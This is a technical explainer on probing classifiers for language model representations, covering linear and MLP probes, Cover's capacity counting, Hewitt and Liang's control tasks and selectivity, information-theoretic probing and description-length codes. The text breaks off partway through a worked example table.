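# Probing language model representations with learned decoders: how probe design can manufacture or hide structure

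## What is a probe, and where can its answer come from?

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal state. The property may be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the positions of the pieces in a board game whose moves the text records. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, researchers commonly conclude that the language model represents the property. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for studying the inner workings of neural networks.

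The probe is itself a trained model, so a score of 97% depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the language model. Crediting the score to the language model alone requires further argument.

### How a probing experiment runs

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector after "river" and another after "savings". A layer's output vector for a token is the token's representation at that layer, also called its hidden state or activation. It has d entries, and d = 4,096 is common in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the entries, so people want a way of reading them.

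Suppose the property is part of speech. The experiment then has five steps:

1. Freeze the language model. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so nothing that the probe learns can leak back into it.
2. Run a collection of sentences through the model and store each word's vector at one chosen layer.
3. Attach a label to each vector, here one of 45 part-of-speech tags from a corpus that linguists have annotated.
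4. Train the probe on one portion of these pairs. It sees the vectors and the labels, never the sentences.
5. Score the probe on the remaining pairs, the held-out data.

The simplest probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W is a table of weights with one row per label and one column per entry of h, and b holds one extra number per label, the bias. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the entries, which serves as the score for that row's label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probability. This is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima for the training to get stuck in.

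An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets an MLP probe respond to combinations of entries that no weighted sum can capture. An MLP probe is also much bigger than a linear one. With 45 labels and d = 4,096, a linear probe has 184,365 adjustable numbers, while an MLP probe with a hidden layer as wide as its input has about 17 million.

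### Where the method came from

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, in which Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to the hidden states of a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without the explicit grammar built into some older translation systems.

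Other researchers wanted a better way to compare sentence embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. The usual test was to use the vectors in a practical task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and see which performed best. This ranked the vectors but revealed little about what information they held. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) instead tested whether the vectors could be used to predict a sentence's length, which words it contained, and their order. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) expanded this approach to ten tasks, including predicting the tense of the main verb and the depth of the parse tree, each with 100,000 training sentences.

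Alain and Bengio, who had a somewhat different aim, studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a linear probe on the raw image got 99% of held-out pictures wrong. The error fell almost steadily from block to block, reaching 31% after the last one. No layer can hold more information about the picture than it receives from the layer before, so the improvement comes from how the information is arranged. A linear probe measures how well that arrangement suits a linear classifier.

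Later users of probes were often less careful about what they were measuring. Belinkov finds that researchers took high scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms, and took low scores to mean that the property was absent.

### What can produce a high score

Researchers hope that a probe succeeds because the representation itself carries the property. For nouns and verbs, this would mean that the language model already produces separate groups of vectors for the two, and the probe only finds the boundary between them.

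But a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself learned in training. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives a toy example. A small language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but a model's representations separate its words into only two classes, with R and S grouped together. If the vectors also identify individual words, the probe can learn from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It then scores well on all three parts of speech, which wrongly suggests that the model distinguishes R from S. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt prefers to compare them to craftspeople, because the result depends on the worker as well as the material.

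A probe can also get its answer from patterns in the dataset. In Adi and colleagues' word-order task, the probe received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. One kind of sentence vector was the average of the word vectors, which is the same for any word order. The probe still reached 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When Adi and colleagues trained on the two word vectors alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Some words tend to come before others in English, and the probe had learned these tendencies. When the researchers shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy with the averaged vectors dropped to chance.

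Such regularities survive even careful design. For their tense task, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main-verb form in the test sentences had served as a main verb in training. A classifier given only word counts, without a neural encoder, still reached 77.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It used the other verbs, which helped because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues do not count this as a confound, since natural language is redundant in this way. That is reasonable, but a good score on the task is still weak evidence that an encoder represents which verb is the main one.

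### When a low score misleads

Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property. They immediately qualified this as "not encoded in a useful way". The qualification matters because a probe's form limits what it can find.

A linear probe can miss a property that the vectors fully determine. For example, suppose vectors with two entries form four clusters at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the property is whether the two entries have the same sign, opposite corners share a label, and no straight line classifies more than three of the four corners correctly. An MLP probe with two hidden units can classify all four. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and their sum is 2 at the corners where the signs agree and 0 at the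 corners where they differ.

In practice the gap is often smaller. Conneau and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on all their encoders and found that linear probes came close to MLPs on most tasks. For one encoder, trained to translate English into French, switching from a linear probe to an MLP raised accuracy on tense from 87.8% to 89.5%. The gain was larger on parse-tree depth, from 45.7% to 51.7%.

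They also got a low score that is hard to interpret. When the probe had to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it scored 17.5% on an encoder trained to reproduce its input sentence, against 91.6% on a plain average of word vectors. A network that can rebuild a sentence must have kept the words somewhere, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored them in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. That is plausible, but the encoder was trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and the test sentences came from books, so it may simply have been poor at rebuilding them. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

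### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can learn a lot by itself in 4,096 dimensions, though it generally can't learn much in two. A counting result shows how much it can learn.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many of the possible ways to split a set of points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. There are 2^p ways to put two labels on p points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of the number that a boundary through the origin can separate in N dimensions, written C(p, N). Add one new point to p old ones. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the enlarged set. It extends to two if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either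 side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N − 1) such cases. Hence

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and, working this out from a single point upwards,

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to N − 1].

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A probe with a bias has a boundary that need not pass through the origin, but appending a constant 1 to every vector reduces it to the case the formula covers, with N = d + 1.

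On a flat sheet, d = 2 and N = 3. Three points that do not lie on a line have 8 labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can produce 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label. Six points have 64 labellings, and a line can produce half of them.

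The same pattern holds in any number of dimensions, d. A linear probe with a bias can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. Cover calls 2(d + 1) the separating capacity, which is two random patterns per adjustable weight. With d = 4,096, the two thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194. So a linear probe can get 100% training accuracy on 3,000 vectors even if each label is assigned by coin toss. By Orhan's approximation for large numbers, the share of labellings the probe can fit drops from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

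Real representations may concentrate in fewer dimensions than they have entries, which lowers these numbers, and penalties on large weights can prevent a probe from fitting perfectly. But Alain and Bengio warned that a probe could still overfit until its readings became meaningless, because some layers of the image classifiers they studied output hundreds of thousands of values per picture. For one network, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen values.

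### Why held-out data solves only part of the problem

The standard defence is to score the probe on data it has not trained on, which works completely against the coin tosses just described. Adding one new vector to the 3,000 training points gives 3,001 points, still below 4,097, so a boundary can classify the training data perfectly and put the new vector in either class. If the new vector's label is another coin toss, the probe will be right half the time, and the held-out score will show that it has learned nothing useful.

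That argument needs every held-out label to be a fresh toss. In text it often isn't, because the same words come back.

A researcher could toss a coin for each of 3,000 words and give every occurrence of a word the same label. At the bottom of the language model, before any context has been mixed in, a word has the same vector each time it appears, ignoring information about its position. A training set of these vectors therefore holds only 3,000 distinct points, however many sentences it contains, and a linear probe can fit them all if they are in general position. The probe then scores 100% on held-out sentences made of the same words, even though the property exists only in the researcher's list of coin tosses. If one in ten words in the test sentences is new, the probe still scores about 95%, because it gets all of the familiar words right and half of the new ones right by chance.

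In higher layers, a word's vector varies with its context, so the fit is less exact. But as long as the word can be identified from its vector, the probe can still learn much of the list. Part-of-speech tagging is especially vulnerable to this because many English words nearly always take the same tag.

Sometimes the design of the dataset can stop a probe from answering from a memorised list of words and their labels. In their tense and number tasks, Conneau and colleagues used different target words for training and test. Adi and colleagues met the problem when they trained probes to tell whether a given word occurred in a given sentence. When the wrong answers were drawn at random from the whole corpus, the probes tended to memorise which words were usually right and which usually wrong, and relied less on the sentence. They therefore drew the wrong answers only from words that were the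 right answer for some other sentence. Neither method is easy to apply to tagging running text, because words like "the" and "of" will appear in both the training and test sets. A researcher can at least measure how much a probe is able to memorise there, by training it on labels drawn at random for each word.

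## How do control tasks measure what a probe can memorise?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this kind of random labelling into a standard check. Alongside the real probe, they train a second probe of the same form on the same representations to predict labels drawn at random for each word. They call this a control task. The language model cannot have learned the labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. If the second probe does well, it must have memorised which word has which label.

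### Building a control task

A word type is a word considered apart from its occurrences, so "bank" is one word type however often it appears in a corpus. A control task gives every occurrence of a word type the same label, whatever the context, so a probe can memorise the labels. There is no rule for it to discover, because each type's label is drawn independently at random.

Hewitt and Liang used the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these tags to each word type, so "dog" might become a preposition and "of" a plural noun in every sentence where they occur. They drew each tag in proportion to its frequency in the real data, so that guessing a common tag would be correct about equally often in both tasks.

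As with the coin tosses, words that are new in the test sentences limit the score. If a share s of the words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, and guessing gets a share c of the others right, the best possible control accuracy is

s + (1 − s)c.

In Hewitt and Liang's other task, the probe has to pick out each word's parent in a dependency tree from all the words in the sentence. Every word except the root attaches to a parent. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked". For the control task, they randomly gave each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These behaviours work in sentences of any length, whereas a fixed random answer such as "the ninth word" would make no sense in a sentence of six words.

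### Selectivity

The measure that comes out of this is a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang computed it for probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. The table gives their results for the first layer, in per cent. The bilinear probe adapts the linear probe to pairs of words. Its score for word j as the parent of word i is h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a matrix of weights. The MLP probes have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

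| Task | Probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | MLP | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
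| | Bilinear | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Bilinear | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| | MLP | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP | dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | MLP | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The default linear and MLP probes are a tenth of a point apart on real part-of-speech tags, but on random tags the linear probe gets 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. Since the MLP can learn arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary, it could have got much of its 97.3% on the real tags by memorising. The control task only measures how well a probe can memorise, though, and a probe trained on the real tags may make little use of that ability. The linear probe can also memorise a lot, as its 71.2% on random tags shows.

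Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often tagged a singular proper noun ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a proper noun, then combines them itself. If they are right, some of the MLP's answers are weak evidence of how ELMo classifies the word.

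### Which settings reduce memorising

Researchers already knew that a probe should not be too powerful, and most limited it with dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training. Dropout did not help the MLP probes on part of speech, whose selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. It is meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises word labels has no such gap, because the same words appear in the test set.

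Making the probe smaller worked better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP lost 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Limiting a linear probe to rank 10, so that it computes all 45 scores from ten weighted sums of the representation, had a similar effect. Cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to about 4,000 or 400 also raised selectivity on part of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general pattern than to memorise a vocabulary. On parent words, the smaller training sets lowered real accuracy too much, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering real accuracy by 1.8 points. Stopping training early made little difference on part of speech.

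The bilinear probe was an exception, as dropout raised both its selectivity, from 6.6 to 16.7, and its accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang got a selectivity of only 7.9 with the weight decay they picked by hand for that probe. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default result, but its results table lists it under dropout.) So no setting works everywhere, and a researcher has to search for one on each task. Code length, a later measure, avoids some of this search by including the probe's own complexity in the score.

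### Two layers, ranked both ways

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but selectivity was higher on the second layer. Their linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, with selectivity of 26.0 and 31.4. Their MLP probe had an accuracy of 97.3% and 97.0%, with selectivity of 4.5 and 8.8.

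They suggest that it may be easier to tell which word a vector belongs to at layer 1, because that layer is closer to the input. Knowing the word helps a great deal with part-of-speech tagging, so the first layer's small lead might reflect better access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

The figures fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the linear probe's control accuracy fell by 6.0 points, from 71.2% to 65.2%, while its real accuracy fell by 0.6. The whole gain in selectivity comes from the drop in control accuracy. A layer that had lost some information about word identity and encoded nothing new about grammar could produce the same figures. Hewitt writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result doesn't confirm the explanation and "merely reopens the question". The pattern also doesn't hold for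 every probe, although the paper describes it as consistent across all of them. On parent words, the bilinear probe did better on layer 1 in both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that control accuracy should stay about the same when the representations change. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers, and on a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values.

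They used a linear probe, an MLP probe and a method of their own. In this third method there is no separate classifier. They train a prefix, up to 200 adjustable vectors placed in front of the input, which gets the frozen language model to output the tag itself. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
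|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell in every row, by 13 points for the linear probe and by 67 for the prefix, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. To succeed, a probe must identify the word from its vector and then output the label it memorised for that word. Identifying the word is easier with some vectors than with others.

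The objection is sound, but it doesn't overturn the method. Hewitt and Liang themselves noted that the probe must identify the word, and their explanation of the two ELMo layers relies on this. No language model encodes the random labels, so a high control score still proves that the probe memorised them. The prefix memorised too, scoring 74.5% on arbitrary tags with the trained network. Li and colleagues argue that the prefix learns little by itself because it does so badly on the random network, but that result shows only that it needs a working language model in order to learn.

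How much control accuracy varies also depends on the set-up. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, which are open language models with published checkpoints. The earliest point was after a single training step, when a network is still close to its random initialisation. Control scores changed very little between then and the end of training, and for many properties the selectivity curve was the accuracy curve shifted down. They trained their probes for ten passes over the data, compared with one in the GPT-2 experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

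Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same representations and dataset. Figures from different settings are hard to compare. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones for an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa. That is a selectivity of 33, compared with 4.5 for Hewitt and Liang's default MLP. But the two experiments differ in language model, corpus and number of tags, and Starace and colleagues stopped training the control probe after as many updates as the real one had needed. The higher selectivity doesn't prove that their probe has less capacity to memorise.

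### The control covers word identity and nothing else

Memorising words helps a probe much less with properties that depend on the sentence than with part of speech. Wang and colleagues probed for dependency length, the distance between a word and its parent, and for depth, the number of steps from a word up to the root of the tree. Selectivity was negative for both properties, in both models and at every checkpoint. The random labels were easier to learn than the real ones because a linear probe can readily identify a word from its vector but has to get the word's depth from context. Selectivity on both properties still rose steadily during training, so a negative value does not by itself show that the model represents nothing about depth.

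The reverse error is also possible, where a probe looks selective even though it does much of the tagging itself. Suppose a probe learns from its training labels that proper nouns ending in -s are plural. This rule may have no counterpart in the language model. But random labels follow no rule about endings, so the ability to learn such a rule doesn't raise control accuracy. The same goes for a probe that computes a property from two others that it can read, as the MLP with two hidden units does with the corners of the square. The control also misses patterns in the dataset, such as the tendency of some words to come before others, unless those patterns depend on the identity of single words.

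### Random labels for each item

Many recent papers use "selectivity" in a weaker sense. Even the survey by Barez and colleagues defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and omits the condition that every occurrence of a word type must get the same label. Without that condition the method fails, because the held-out labels are independent of the training labels and no probe can predict them better than chance.

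For items that never repeat, such as exam questions, the consequence is easy to work out. Let each of 200 questions have a random answer from A to D, all four equally likely, and train a probe on 160 of them. Say that on the other 40 it outputs A with frequency q_A, B with frequency q_B, and so on. The test labels are independent of everything the probe has seen, so its expected accuracy is

q_A/4 + q_B/4 + q_C/4 + q_D/4 = 1/4.

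This is true of a linear probe, an MLP with a billion weights, and a rule that always outputs A. If a probe gets 70% on the real answers, its expected selectivity is 45 points regardless of its capacity. Subtracting chance accuracy from 70% gives the same number without training a second probe.

Hewitt and Liang contrast their control tasks with the fully random labels that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used in 2017 to show that neural networks can fit noise. A powerful model can fit such labels more accurately than a weak one on the training data, but no model can predict them better than chance on held-out data.

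In a real case close to the exam example, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026, *Cosine Misleads*) studied five versions of a model that answers questions about images. They trained linear probes to predict the answer letter from hidden states with 2,048 entries. For the control, they gave each of 191 questions a random letter and scored the probes on questions left out of training. They report selectivity above 25 points for all five versions at the position where the model produces its answer, and conclude that the result is not an artefact of the probe. But each probe had only about 153 training questions, and by Cover's count, a linear probe with 2,048 inputs can fit every possible labelling of that many points in general position. The probes could therefore have memorised all their training labels, and the control score would still be near 25%. Testing on new questions is what protects the result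 from memorisation.

The control also gave too low a baseline here, because the real answers were unevenly spread. There were 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds, so always answering A is right 37% of the time. The weakest of the five versions scored 48.7%, which is nearly 24 points above chance but less than 12 above always answering A. Zhang and colleagues also probed an earlier position and argue that the answer is not readable there. Four of the five versions scored lower at that position than always answering A would, which supports their argument.

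Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, created control tasks by shuffling labels between whole sequences. One task was to read off how deeply nested a position is in a string of brackets. Guessing from the position alone gives 24.23%. The control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes reached 100%. On the two other tasks, the control scores were just as close to the baseline. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tests 13 language models on a three-way classification. Shuffled labels gave 32.8% for both a model with 90 million parameters and one with 32 billion, while real labels gave 69% and 90%, respectively.

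Shuffled labels don't measure what a probe can memorise, but they have other uses. They show how well a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the representations, and a researcher can test statistically whether the real score is higher, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does. They can also show that a high accuracy is misleading. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, reports 95% to 97% accuracy for a probe of speech acts, but a selectivity of only 5 to 21 points, because one class makes up 84% to 96% of the test examples.

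To adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to a new task, a researcher has to identify what recurs between training and test and assign the random labels to it. In tagging, this is still the word, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also assigns one random tag to each word. If a probe could memorise positions in a text instead, each position would need a fixed random label.

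The alternative is to keep the test words out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this when it probes for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, so it needs no control task. Running one anyway can mislead. Wang and colleagues ran control tasks for word-frequency statistics, although their training and test sets shared no words or word sequences. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. The control probes had nothing to learn that would apply to the test set, and they did worse than guessing the mean, so their R² was negative. Subtracting a negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

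## Should a probe be simple or as powerful as possible?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, which are usually small. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. This advice follows from the paper's definition of what a probe measures.

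### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues treat a probe as a way of estimating mutual information, the number of bits that a representation provides about a property. Let T be a word's part-of-speech tag and R its representation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

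I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each tag given each representation, p. A probe supplies estimates of these probabilities, q. Its average loss on held-out words, the cross-entropy, has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Sampling error aside, the loss is therefore never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, and H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe has a smaller KL term and gives a tighter bound.

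For English, Pimentel and colleagues put the tag's entropy, H(T), at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the representations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also correct but less informative.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe learns the task by bringing its predicted distribution, q, closer to the true distribution, p, which depends on the representation and the language, not on the probe. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, since people who learn a language have to memorise its words.

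### No representation holds more than its sentence

A trained language model computes its representations from the sentence, S, and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a computation cannot add information about anything:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The reverse also holds if the sentence can be recovered from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors. They consider this a mild assumption because, ignoring rounding, two vectors of real numbers have zero probability of matching exactly. Some function then turns R back into S, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), so the two quantities must be equal.

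So BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. The same is true of every layer, and even of an untrained network, as long as no two sentences get the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in representations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, using a public key that everyone knows. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message has as much mutual information with the topic as the plain text does. But no practical classifier could identify the topic from the encrypted message. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a simpler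 example in which every sentence has its own number. That number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does.

Nobody would say that a serial number represents grammar. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that probes shouldn't estimate mutual information. BERT processes a sentence in a way that makes some properties easier to read, but mutual information doesn't reflect this because it allows unlimited further processing. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they recommend that future research define "ease of extraction" properly. They point out that counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

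### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and they replaced control tasks with what they call control functions. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function, c, changes the representation. Theirs removes the context: it maps a word's representation to the word and then to a fixed vector for that word. The information gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

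They estimated both entropies with MLP probes, training 50 for each estimate and keeping the best. The language model was a multilingual version of BERT, and the fixed vectors came from fastText, which learns one vector per word partly from the word's spelling. They ran the comparison in eleven languages, for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its parent, such as "subject" or "object". The table gives the results for four of the languages, in bits.

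| Language | H(T), tags | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of H(T). It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word itself provides most of what a probe needs for tagging, which makes tagging a poor test of what context adds.

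The negative gains can't be true values, since c(R) is computed from R and so cannot contain more information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to limited training data. Another of their baselines, which gave each word an arbitrary vector that the probe adjusted during training, shows how large such errors can be. These vectors identify the word just as fastText's do, so in theory they provide the same information about the tag. In English, however, they left the probe with 0.64 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText. This 0.25-bit difference comes entirely from how easy the vectors are to learn from, and it is larger than BERT's whole gain over fastText.

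Perfect probes wouldn't help either. With them, the gain would equal the information that a sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. That quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model that represents different sentences differently.

### Are the two kinds of control equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They rewrote the probe's loss as

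cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low loss can result from a representation that holds a lot of information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. In Turkish, for example, the probe did better on fastText vectors than on BERT vectors because the probe's fit was closer on fastText, even though the BERT vectors contain at least as much information.

They then compared the two controls. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of mutual information is

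KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + a constant

where the subscript c marks the control experiment. The error in the estimated gain has the same form without the constant. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is done well.

Their proof makes the strong assumptions that the random tags are independent of the representations and that the altered representations are independent of the real tags. The original controls meet neither condition. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, any representation that identifies the word also determines its random tag. Pimentel and colleagues removed the word's context but kept the word itself, which usually indicates its part of speech.

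The experiments also give little support for treating selectivity and information gain as equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes with more than 10,000 different settings by each criterion and measured the agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because they got equally low figures, from 0.06 to 0.18, when they kept the same control and only switched from accuracy to cross-entropy. A better reading is that all these rankings depend heavily on the metric. The correlations are too low to support the description in Belinkov's survey of the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

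### Description length: charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried to measure the effort of extraction by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels, but Bob needs the probe to decode them, so the total, called the code length, also includes the bits needed to communicate the probe.

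Voita and Titov compute it in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for weights that need not be. The code length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[log₂ p_θ(y₁ | x₁) + … + log₂ p_θ(yₙ | xₙ)]

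where x₁ to xₙ are the representations, y₁ to yₙ are the labels, and E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe. It rises as training moves the weights away from the prior and pins them down more exactly. The second term is the cost of the labels.

In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed. She sends the first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the code length is

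t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_{S−1}(block S)]

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice has 80 labels of four kinds, so each label takes two bits to encode without a probe. One set of labels follows a simple pattern in the representations, and the other is a control task.

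| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, real | Total, real | Bits per label, random | Total, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
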